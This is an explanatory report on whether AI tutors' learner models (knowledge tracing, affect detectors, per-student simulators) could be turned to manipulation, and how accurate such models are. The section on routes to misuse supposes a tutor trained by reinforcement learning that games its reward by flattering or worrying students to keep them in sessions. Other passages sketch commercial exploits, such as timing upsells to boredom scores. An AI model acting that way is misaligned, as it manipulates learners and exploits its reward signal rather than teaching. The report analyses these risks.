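# How detailed models of learners could be used for manipulation

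## What a learner model is and when influence becomes manipulation

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one person at a time and adapts to that person's answers. Many tutors adapt their teaching using a learner model, which is a running estimate of the person's knowledge, errors, emotional state or motivation. The idea is decades old. Designers of early systems such as AutoTutor had to write every feedback rule by hand, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues recount in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026). A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can now act as a fluent tutor after a single prompt, and products like Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of students.

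A learner model that describes what a person fails to understand, when they tire and what brings them back to work can help someone teach them better. It could also help a seller or a political campaign decide what to say to them, and when. Researchers have largely not measured how much it would help.

### What a tutor records and what it infers

Just before eight in the evening on 20 August 2013, a student on ASSISTments, an American mathematics tutoring platform, opened a problem about proportion and typed the correct answer, 3.8. ASSISTments later released its logs for that school year. EduData's *ASSISTments2012-2013 Data Analysis* reproduces the student's entry for this problem, along with statistics for all 6.1 million entries.

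| | This problem | Median of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 25.7 seconds | 22.3 seconds |
| Attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Hints | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred frustration (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Inferred confusion (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inferred concentration (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Inferred boredom (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The top three rows are events. The other four are the output of an affect detector, a program that infers states such as boredom from behaviour or sensors. These scores are somewhat suspect, because the detector rated this student as extremely bored but also gave a concentration score of 0.77, the highest in the file.

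The platform also keeps a time-stamped list of every action on a problem. Its guide for researchers, *an explanation on how to interpret our data sets*, describes a marker for students who ask for the last hint, which generally contains the answer. If the field for the first action is blank, the student clicked on the problem and did nothing else, so the data include abandoned problems too. For the student above, the boredom estimate was zero on a rounding problem in October and 0.44 on an integer problem in March, which the student got wrong after less than nine seconds. Three problems are too few to show a trend, but the file holds about 130 per student on average, which might be enough.

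Such logs carry information about more than the lesson. The download page for ASSISTments' *2012 13 school data with affect* lists studies in which the platform's researchers used middle-school tutoring logs to predict state test scores, then who would enrol in college years later, and then whether those students would choose a science or technology major. None of the listed studies set out to change the students' choices.

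### The three parts of a learner model

Knowledge is the oldest part of a learner model. For each skill, the system estimates the chance that the learner has it (the mastery probability), and it may also keep a list of misconceptions. Emotional state includes confusion, frustration and boredom, and can shift within minutes. Motivation changes more slowly and includes interest in the subject, goals, and self-efficacy, meaning a person's belief that they can succeed. *LLM Agents for Education* (2025), a survey of tutoring systems built on language models, instead counts motivation as an emotional factor. Separating them is useful here because a persuader could use gaps in knowledge to choose claims the person cannot check, emotional state to decide when to speak, and motivation to decide what to promise.

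Few real systems hold all of this. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) describes the leading methods of learner modelling as built mostly on sequences of questions and answers, and finds emotion and motivation underrepresented in most educational AI. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutors and found an explicit model of the learner's state in only 20. In 14 of those, the tutor used the estimate to choose what to do next.

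In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students in five British secondary schools. The model's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, but nothing about earlier tutoring sessions. Some systems do keep the kind of detailed, lasting profile that raises concerns about manipulation, but others, like this one, work well without it.

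### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

In this report, persuasion means any communication meant to change a person's belief or behaviour, including honest argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but a manipulator can also work without deceiving, for instance by playing on a fear the person already has. Real conversations often mix rational persuasion and manipulation, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and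 also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) lays out the main positions. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition covers a message secretly timed to a moment of weakness, but it fits poorly with nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they are very hard to miss.

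Noggle's own theory is that a manipulator works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, attention to something that hardly matters, or an emotion out of proportion to the situation, while pressure gets the target to give in against their better judgement. Whether pressure works this way is disputed. Michael Klenk instead counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method gives the target any reason to go along.

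This report defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. The definition covers both hidden messages and guilt trips, and it doesn't require that anybody intended the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), keeps the 2024 division but defines manipulation as deliberate, which is an awkward word for a program shaped by training. The broader definition leaves some cases unclear. A graphic warning about smoking, for example, may move people who learn nothing new from it, but few would call it manipulation.

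Nudges are a borderline case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term for subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate will probably get more consent than one who quotes a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the risk somehow. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle anyone to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

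El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that the method itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. Either can occur alone. If a tutor invents a story about a failed exam to scare a student into finishing their algebra, the student may well be better off for the algebra, but the tutor has still caused process harm. If the tutor instead makes an honest, well-argued case for a paid course, and the family buys it and then cannot pay the rent, the family has suffered outcome harm without being manipulated.

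### Why tutoring is a hard case

By these definitions, a good tutor looks suspicious. It decides what the student attends to. It withholds answers it knows, which Adak and colleagues say good tutors often do. It also builds trust and sustains motivation, both of which *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), reviewing research on human tutoring, lists among the things that make tutors effective.

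The LearnLM trial shows how closely good teaching and persuasive technique overlap. Human tutors reviewed each of the model's messages before it was sent and changed about a quarter of them. Of those edits, 44% slowed or shortened the questioning to avoid exasperating the student, and about another 20% adjusted tone or persona. One tutor, who liked to have rapport with her students, regretted that the model could not greet a returning student as someone it knew. El-Sayed and colleagues list both retaining information about a user and building rapport among the mechanisms that make AI more persuasive. They think rapport with an AI carries some process harm in itself, because friendly behaviour suggests feelings that the system does not have.

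Forbidding tutors to personalise would be a poor way to prevent manipulation, because a tutor needs some idea of what a student understands in order to argue honestly at all. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and they come close to requiring it when they say that arguing with someone in terms they cannot follow is not rational persuasion. They worry that the information used to personalise also makes manipulative tactics work better, as when someone picks out an anxious person for a frightening message.

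One way to distinguish manipulation from other influence is to ask whether the tactic would still work if it were explained to the learner. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says manipulation involves a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. A tutor can tell a student "I'm holding back the answer so that you find your own mistake" and the tactic will still work. An app that offers a paid upgrade whenever its boredom estimate passes 0.9 would probably sell fewer upgrades if it explained the timing. The test misses open pressure, though, because a student can know exactly why an app is making them feel guilty about a missed day and still give in.

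So a second check should look at how the tutor affects the student's own judgement. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, lists over-trust in AI authority as a risk, which it identifies when a response presents the tutor as unquestionably correct or discourages the learner from checking what it says. It also lists taking meaningful choices away from the learner and becoming a primary source of emotional support. A tutor can be warm, withhold answers and set the order of topics without doing any of these things.

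Manipulation may be wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more career options and improves her thinking. On balance, she may end up with more control over her life, but many philosophers would still say the teacher should have found another way.

### Four routes to misuse

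The company that sells a tutor is the most obvious party that could use a learner model for manipulation, because it already holds the model and has subscriptions to renew. It would only have to change the system's objective, the quantity the system tries to increase, from learning to sales or time in the app. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which argues in favour of personalised models, concedes that such systems might gradually move people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. This is a prediction that isn't based on measurements of any product.

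The political half of that prediction involves a separate route to manipulation, because the agenda comes from the customer. A ministry could buy a history tutor, or an employer a training tutor, and instruct it to favour certain conclusions, even if the vendor meant well. Learners would have little say, since schools and employers usually choose the software.

Data can outlast the arrangement under which it was collected. A thief may copy it, or a company may buy a failing tutoring firm and acquire its records. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) warns about insecure storage of student data, from performance metrics to behavioural patterns, and adds that students often have little understanding of what a system collects. The warning is general and isn't based on a particular breach. The ASSISTments file, which is shared legitimately, shows how easily such data can be distributed.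 It contains inferred boredom and frustration for more than 46,000 students, identified by number, and is available through a download link. Stolen records would be less convenient for manipulation than a working tutor, because the thief would still need a way to reach the student.

The last route to manipulation doesn't require a bad actor. Developers increasingly train tutors by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, and they often use simulated students to react to the tutor. Adak and colleagues warn that if the simulated student is easy to exploit, the tutor earns its reward for the wrong thing without anyone noticing. If the reward depends partly on whether the student continues the session, a tutor might learn to keep students there by flattering them or making them slightly worried, and a learner model would let it work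 out which students each tactic works on. Philosophers who define manipulation as intentional, such as Massimo Renzo, would hesitate to call this manipulation. Klenk's view fits this case better, because such training doesn't check whether the student had a good reason to stay.

### How much the profile adds

An AI can persuade people it knows nothing about. That makes the size of the threat from learner models a question about a difference, which can be written as

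added effect of the profile = influence with the profile − influence without it,

with the same AI, the same topic and the same kind of people on both sides. If a chatbot moves opinion by ten points on average without a profile and by eleven with one, the profile adds one point. In that case deleting every learner model would leave ten-elevenths of the influence in place, and rules about student data would be a weak defence against persuasive AI. If the figures were two and eleven, the data would be nearly the whole problem. An experiment that compares a personalised chatbot with no chatbot at all cannot tell these two worlds apart.

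Results from outside education conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. They suggest that "personalisation" may have meant different things in the two studies.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured the added effect of a real tutoring profile on what people believe or choose. The nearest work uses general chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked over several sessions to a chatbot that drew on memory, one that drew on survey answers, or a control. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how competent or appropriate they found the chatbot, or to how much they regretted what they had shared or decided. These are participants' feelings about the interaction, which could stay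 the same even if the chatbot influenced them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studies trust and reliance when a chatbot fits its answers to the user's background. It notes that learners are in a special position because they have limited prior knowledge to help them decide whether to trust an answer.

That is also why the numbers from either study may not apply to tutoring. A survey records what people say about themselves, while a tutoring profile records what they got wrong, how long they hesitated and when they gave up. The profile could be a better guide to influencing them than a survey, or a much worse one.

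## Estimating what a learner knows

How useful a tutoring profile would be to a persuader depends partly on how much a tutor can tell from a person's answers. In knowledge tracing, researchers use a person's sequence of answers to estimate whether they have mastered each skill and to predict their next answer. Nobody can observe mastery directly, and a student may guess right or make a careless mistake, so any method has to allow for misleading answers.

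### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in the mid-1990s. It handles each skill separately and assumes that a student either has the skill or lacks it. Four numbers drive its estimate of the mastery probability, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, set out:

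- The prior, P(L), is the chance that the student has the skill before the first question.
- The slip rate, S, is the chance of a wrong answer from a student who has the skill.
- The guess rate, G, is the chance of a right answer from a student who lacks it.
- The learning rate, T, is the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up while working on a question.

Developers fit these numbers to the answers of earlier students. The program then updates P(L) after every answer.

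A student learning to add fractions might have a prior of 0.40, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. She can get the first question right by having the skill and not slipping, which has probability 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or by lacking the skill and guessing correctly, which has probability 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Her chance of a right answer is therefore 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48.

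Suppose she does get it right. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is the probability of having the skill and answering correctly, divided by the total probability of a correct answer:

P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G] = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

She may also have learned something from the question, so the program adds a learning step:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer)) × T = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79

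Her next answer is wrong. She may have slipped, or she may never have had the skill:

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)] = 0.079 / (0.079 + 0.170) = 0.32

The learning step raises this to 0.42, so after two questions the estimate is almost back where it started. If she had made the mistake first and then answered correctly, the estimate would be 0.62, because she could have learned the skill in between. The estimate also depends on the guess rate. On a true-or-false question, with a guess rate of 0.50, her first right answer would have raised the estimate only to 0.55 before the learning step.

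### Adding difficulty and connections between skills

In its standard form, Bayesian knowledge tracing gives the same credit for an easy question as for a hard one on the same skill. Item response theory, the framework behind modern exams, includes difficulty. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, use a version of its simplest model:

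chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

A student whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With α set to 1, a student one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. A larger α makes the chance rise more steeply with ability. Exam scoring usually treats ability as fixed during the test, which suits a single sitting better than a year of lessons.

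In 2015, Chris Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four numbers with a neural network. The network processes a student's answers in order, each coded by skill and whether it was right, and keeps a running summary as a long list of numbers. After each answer, it estimates the student's chance of success on every skill in the course, so a right answer about fractions can raise the estimate for ratios. People cannot easily interpret the running summary, whereas a teacher could check every step of the fractions example with a calculator.

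The two methods also produce slightly different estimates. Deep knowledge tracing gives the chance of a right answer, which people often call "mastery" too. In the example above, a mastery probability of 0.79 meant a 75% chance of getting the next question right.

### Specialised models against language models

A chat tutor could in principle skip all of this and ask a language model to judge the student. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (December 2025), Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues compared deep knowledge tracing with Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta. They used 450,146 answers by 7,981 students from ASSISTments' 2009–2010 logs, training on 80% of the students and testing on a separate 10%. Llama received each student's history as a list of quiz numbers, skill names and results, and had to predict whether the next answer would be correct (1)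 or incorrect (0).

The researchers' main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Deep knowledge tracing scored 0.83. Llama scored 0.69, which rose to 0.77 after the researchers trained it on the student records. Before that training, Llama correctly predicted 20% of the wrong answers, compared with 64% for deep knowledge tracing. Deep knowledge tracing took 51 seconds to train on modest hardware, while Llama took 198 hours on two high-end chips.

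The researchers also checked whether each estimate rose after a right answer and fell after a wrong one. It moved the wrong way 41% of the time for deep knowledge tracing, 50% for Llama and 45% for the trained Llama. Hooshyar and colleagues describe the specialised model's updates as directionally correct, which seems generous. But the measure is somewhat harsh, because it would also count some Bayesian updates as errors. With the numbers from the fractions example, a wrong answer by a student at 0.05 moves the Bayesian estimate up to 0.16, since the learning step raises it more than the mistake lowers it.

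Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues at Eedi, the maths platform in the LearnLM trial, made a similar comparison in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, presented at the 2026 Educational Data Mining conference. They trained specialised models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students, then predicted 64,000 answers by 1,600 other students, skipping each student's first ten questions. Their own model got 72.8% of predictions right and deep knowledge tracing got 71.8%. Language models without extra training got between 33.5% and 66.5%, and the lowest score came from a tiny model that often failed to answer in the required format. Making 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost less than $2 with the specialised models and about $2,300 with GPT-4o mini.

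One objection is that Hooshyar and colleagues gave Llama little to reason about, since a quiz number doesn't reveal what the question asked. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, gave four larger models the full text of every question and each student's actual answers. The models still barely beat a program that always predicts a right answer. Lengthening the history from 50 past questions to 400 made almost no difference. Here are the three studies side by side, by percentage of predictions that were correct:

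| | Hooshyar and colleagues | Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Worden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "right" | 59% | 66.5% | 51.3% |
| Best language model, no extra training | 64% | 66.5% | 56.2% |
| Language model trained on student records | 72% | 71.0% | not tested |
| Best specialised model | 75% | 72.8% | not tested |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the researchers drew different samples of questions. But within each of the first two columns, most of the improvement comes from training on other students' records rather than from the choice of model. A company that holds millions of answers would therefore have an advantage over an outsider who pastes one stolen profile into a chatbot. That advantage may be shrinking, because the newest language models may make better use of a single student's history than the models in the three studies, which were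 all small or dated by the end of 2026.

### Predicting the wrong answer

A persuader would often learn more from a person's particular mistake than from knowing that they lack a skill. Some tutoring companies design their questions to reveal which mistake a student is making. Eedi has a library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option corresponds to a common misconception, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. When a student picks a wrong option, the platform shows a hint written for that mistake.

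A wrong answer can have several causes. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give the example of a student who writes that (−2)² = −4. The student may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, multiplied −2 by 2 instead of squaring it, or understood squaring but made a slip. Asking for (−3)² would help, because the two misconceptions give different answers, −9 and −6. Asking for (−2)³ could miss the first misconception, because a student who misplaces the minus sign would still get the correct answer, −8.

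Right answers can also mislead about what a learner knows. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) uses 20,964 responses from Eedi students who also explained their answers in writing. In 1.6% of these responses, the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the explanations averaged 16 words and some were too brief to judge.

*Option Tracing* (Ghosh, Raspat and Lan, 2021) extended knowledge tracing to predict the exact option a student would choose. On about 15 million answers from Eedi, its models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the most popular option. On EdNet, a larger Korean dataset, the gain was only about two percentage points.

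One reason may be that students are inconsistent. Ghosh and colleagues looked at students who had chosen an answer that comes from working left to right and ignoring the order of operations. On another question that offered an answer based on the same mistake, only 51% of them chose it, and 34% got the question right. The first mistake would have been poor evidence that a student held a settled false belief.

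Language models are particularly bad at predicting which wrong answer a student will give. When a student's answer was wrong, the models that Worden and colleagues tested predicted that exact answer between 3.7% and 13.5% of the time. Many of the questions were fill-in-the-blank, which makes the answer much harder to predict than when there are only four options.

Newer methods model the faulty reasoning itself. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) trains models to infer a misconception from a wrong answer and to predict the answer a given misconception would produce. Keeping only the cases where the two agree raised the precision of generated wrong options from 22.6% to 37.1%. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) applies a similar idea to individual students. It reconstructs the reasoning behind a student's past mistakes, groups the mistakes by concept, and uses them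 to predict the student's wrong answer to a new question.

That last method is meant to write quiz options that will tempt a particular student. This is useful for diagnosis, and a dishonest persuader might want to choose false claims the same way. But the method predicts the errors a student makes unprompted while solving a problem, not whether the student would believe a false statement from someone else.

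### Tracing knowledge from conversation

A chat tutor may ask very few standard questions. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each of the tutor's messages as a question and the student's reply as right or wrong. They ask a language model to describe the student's level in one word, and use how strongly it favours "GOOD" over "BAD" as the ability score. They score the difficulty of the tutor's next question in the same way, using "HARD" and "EASY", and put both numbers into the formula from item response theory. They then train the model on the results of past conversations.

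On 393 real conversations from Eedi, this method reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for deep knowledge tracing. Language models therefore have the advantage when the evidence is free text, the reverse of what the studies of answer logs found. An AUC of 0.65 is still weak, though some of the error may come from the scoring, because another language model judged which replies were correct. On conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, the method reached an AUC of 0.77. Simulated students seem to be more predictable than real ones, so results that rely on them probably overstate the tutor's performance.

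*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for identifying the misconception behind a student's answer. The researchers used 922 conversations from a tutoring platform and 546 misconception labels from human tutors, so most misconceptions appeared only once. One language model writes a guess about the student's mistake, a search finds the labels closest in meaning to that guess, and another language model ranks them. With training, a fairly small model did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving Claude the whole list of labels and asking it to choose worked badly.

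The researchers kept only conversations in which the tutor was at least 75% sure of the diagnosis, so these were the easier cases. The chat sometimes added little. In their worked example, a student chose 14 as the value of 7² and then typed only "help", "49" and "ok". The system concluded that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. This is close to the tutor's diagnosis, but it could have been guessed from the answer of 14 alone.

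### Simulating an individual student

The most ambitious learner models each imitate one person. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built simulators of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. Few of them had left enough data to train a model from scratch. The maths students, for example, had about 153 training records each. The researchers therefore first trained a small language model on the pooled records of other learners in the same subject, then adjusted a copy of it to fit each person.

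The researchers tested how well each simulator matched its person on material it had not seen:

| | StudentSim | GPT-5.4 with the person's history | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: same move as the player | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 (Maia2, a chess model) |
| English: similar pattern of errors | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 (untrained small model) |
| Maths: same option as the student | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.49 (untrained small model) |

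The chess result is impressive, but the maths result is much less so, because the gap between StudentSim and GPT-5.4 is about 26 answers out of 990. A persuader with access to a strong general model might gain little from building a simulator of each student's maths.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the simulators responded to teaching. After a wrong move or answer, the simulator received a tutor's explanation and tried again. StudentSim's second attempt was correct about 91% of the time in chess and 92% in maths, against 72% and 71% for GPT-5.4. However, the score compares the second attempt with the correct answer, not with what the real person did after receiving help. A simulator that followed every explanation would get full marks, even if the student it modelled often resisted correction. In chess and maths, the explanations also came from a language model.

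Someone who wants to rehearse manipulative arguments on a copy of a person needs the copy to accept and reject the same arguments the person would. There is reasonable evidence that StudentSim copies people's moves and mistakes, but its test of responsiveness does not measure whether it copies their reactions to a message.

A simulator can still be useful. The researchers used one to train a chess tutor, rewarding explanations that led the simulated player to a better move. Competitive players judged 90.5% of the trained tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before training. The researchers used the pooled simulator, so the improvement did not depend on a profile of any particular player.

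*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) uses a method that is easier to inspect. It links each step of a correct solution to the wrong option that a student would reach by failing that step. For example, a student who inverts a unit rate reaches the option containing the inverted fraction. Human reviewers check each link by working through the solution and making the mistake on purpose.

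### Thin records, gaming and the passage of time

Estimates are least reliable when a tutor has just started working with a learner. Hooshyar and colleagues divided students into those with steady results and those who kept switching between right and wrong answers. For steady students, the error rate of deep knowledge tracing fell from about 30% early in the sequence to 12% late in it. For the others, it fell only from 31% to 27%.

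Many learners leave only a short record. Among the English essays that Yang and colleagues used, the median learner had written three, and more than two-thirds of learners had written five or fewer. A profile built from a term of daily maths practice draws on far more data than one built from a few visits to a writing app, even if both products advertise personalisation.

Students also game the system by trying to get through the material without learning it, for example by guessing rapidly or clicking through the hints until the answer appears. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects knowledge tracing by corrupting the training data and checking predictions on clean data. Turning right answers into wrong ones, to imitate careless guessing, lowered AUC by 15.2% on average. Imitating students who abuse hints lowered it by 1.8%, and imitating students who try each option in turn had almost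 no effect. These were simulations with up to half of the data corrupted, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary classrooms.

The averages also don't show how gaming distorts the estimate for the student who does it. If the student in the fractions example copied her first answer from a hint and the program counted it as right, her mastery estimate would jump from 0.40 to 0.79 even though she had shown no skill. ASSISTments avoids some of this by giving no credit for a right answer after a hint. A student who guesses carelessly, by contrast, looks less capable than they are. These errors give learners a small defence against profiling, but they also make their teaching worse.

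Another problem is that the standard Bayesian method models learning but not forgetting. If the estimate is 0.79 in June and the student does no maths over the summer, it is still 0.79 in September. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by using only short sessions. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses a method that assumes knowledge stays constant, but many of its Eedi records stretched over days or months. The researchers therefore kept only single sessions of at least 40 questions with gaps of no more than three minutes, which left 623 sequences.

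Predicting the next answer well is therefore weak evidence that an estimate will hold months later or outside the tutoring app. Adak and colleagues warn that if the listed skills are wrong or too broad, a system can produce consistent estimates that are educationally meaningless. They found that only 9 of 88 studies included a learner estimate, a teaching action based on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a measured outcome. Evidence on delayed retention and on transfer to new problems was even more limited.

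### What a persuader could read from the estimate

Someone with a good profile of a learner's maths skills could tell which calculations the learner is likely to get wrong, and sometimes how. They could not tell how the learner votes, what they want to buy or whom they trust, because skill in algebra is weak evidence of political or consumer beliefs. It may give some indication of whether the learner would spot a misleading statistic, but that is an inference about general numeracy that the studies above did not test.

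A low mastery estimate also leaves out how firmly a person holds a mistaken idea. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student who has never heard of compound interest may have the same mastery probability as one who is certain of the wrong formula. A persuader would want to treat them differently, since only the second student has a view to defend.

Using each student's history made Ghosh and colleagues' predictions of answers on Eedi about nine points more accurate than always picking the most popular option. That gain could be useful to someone who sends a million messages and doesn't mind many misses. But it is a gain in predicting answers, and finding out how much, if at all, it would increase influence would take an experiment that measures influence.

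The estimate becomes more dangerous when the persuasion concerns the subject being taught, as it can in finance, health or civics. Suppose a personal finance tutor records that a student consistently calculates interest on the original sum alone. On a loan of $1,000 at 20% a year, with nothing repaid for five years, the student would expect to owe $2,000, but with annual compounding the debt would be $2,488. A lender who saw the profile would know that the student is likely to underestimate the cost, and could quote the annual rate and leave out the total. The lender would still have to find out whether the student wanted a loan.

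## Detecting confusion, boredom and motivation

A mastery estimate does little to help a persuader choose when to act. It would be more useful to know when a student is confused, bored or about to give up, but students rarely say so. Among 1,167 replies that students had given to AutoTutor, the psychologists D'Mello and Graesser found only one, "I'm confused", that named an emotion. Videos of the sessions showed plenty of emotion, so a tutoring program that responds to emotion has to detect it from other signs.

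### How researchers build an affect detector

The usual method starts with people watching a classroom. Ryan Baker and his colleagues developed a protocol called BROMP, in which trained observers look at one student at a time, in a fixed order, and take up to 20 seconds to label the student's state. To qualify, observers must agree with their trainer at a kappa above 0.6, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

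In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) followed this protocol with middle-school students using MATHia, an American maths program. Observers recorded 830 labels for 163 students. About 71% of the labels were engaged concentration, 13% confusion, 10% boredom and 5% frustration. The researchers matched each label to the student's log and calculated 157 features, such as the number of errors and attempts, giving priority to the 20 seconds before the label. For each state, they trained a classifier to separate moments with that label from all others. They divided the students into four groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other three, so every test used new students.

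Other researchers have used different labels or sensors. Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues built two sets of detectors for the science game Crystal Island, one from observers' labels and the other from students' own reports (*Says Who?*). Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues built detectors that used video of students' faces and movements (*Using video to automatically detect learner affect*, 2016). The table gives each detector's AUC for telling moments with a given state from moments without it.

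| | MATHia logs, observers' labels | Crystal Island logs, observers' labels | Crystal Island logs, students' reports | Video, observers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Confusion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Frustration | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Concentration | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Most of these scores are closer to chance than to perfect detection, though some deep-learning detectors have approached 0.8 for many states. Detectors using a camera did no better than those using click logs, which are much easier to collect.

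General-purpose AI models have done worse with cameras. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tested four models that can interpret images, without training them for the task. Their agreement with the engagement labels was close to chance, and small changes to the prompt drastically changed the results. GPT-4o sometimes refused to analyse individual faces. European Union law also largely bans inferring emotions from faces in schools, so a company looking for a usable signal would probably start with the logs.

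### When observers and students disagree

The Crystal Island study shows that measured boredom can depend heavily on who supplies the labels. A character in the game periodically texted the 124 students to ask how they felt. Students chose "bored" in 32% of their reports, while observers recorded boredom in only 5% of their observations. Timing could explain some of this gap, because the character mostly asked at particular milestones.

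Zambrano and colleagues then ran both sets of detectors on the same 15,964 clips of play, each 20 seconds long. The two confusion detectors had almost no correlation (0.01). The two boredom detectors had a correlation of 0.09, and the self-report boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observer-based confusion detector (0.17). The best match between the two sets was for happiness, at 0.24.

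Students who scored high on either boredom detector also tended to report less interest in the subject, which suggests that both detectors measure something useful. The correlations were −0.31 for the self-report version and −0.27 for the observers' version. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that students report feelings tied to their underlying motivation, while observers capture what is visible at the time. Observers may therefore miss the boredom of a student who finds microbiology dull but keeps working.

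Separate classifiers can also give contradictory scores, because they aren't required to be consistent with each other. That may be why the ASSISTments student in the first section came out as both extremely bored and highly focused.

### Whether detectors work on different students

In the MATHia study, the confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. For students who identified with a particular West African nationality, it was 0.55, barely better than chance. The groups contained only 13, 21 and 18 students, so Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as reasons to investigate further. The frustration detector, however, had a higher AUC for the West African students (0.79) than overall (0.74).

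Earlier results also conflict. Nasiar and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which detectors failed to transfer between urban, suburban and rural students, and a 2024 study in which face-based detectors made more mistakes on students with darker skin. But in *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found that models trained on one group of students worked about as well on the others. They used a year of logs from 69,174 students on an online maths platform, and grouped the students by demographics and by how they used the platform.

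Dataset size might explain some of the disagreement, though the studies also differed in other ways. If it does, a company with a national user base would have less trouble with transfer than a researcher with a few classrooms. The company would still need to check whether its detector worked in another product, which is a harder test than trying it on different users of the same one.

### Why a tutor wants to know about confusion

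Confusion is often a normal part of learning something difficult. A student who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones has to notice that this belief conflicts with the evidence before they can correct it. In D'Mello and Graesser's model, a student who resolves the conflict goes back to concentrating, while one who stays stuck for too long becomes frustrated, then bored, and may give up. They propose a "zone of optimal confusion", in which the problem is large enough to notice but not too large or prolonged to handle. They had not measured the zone's limits.

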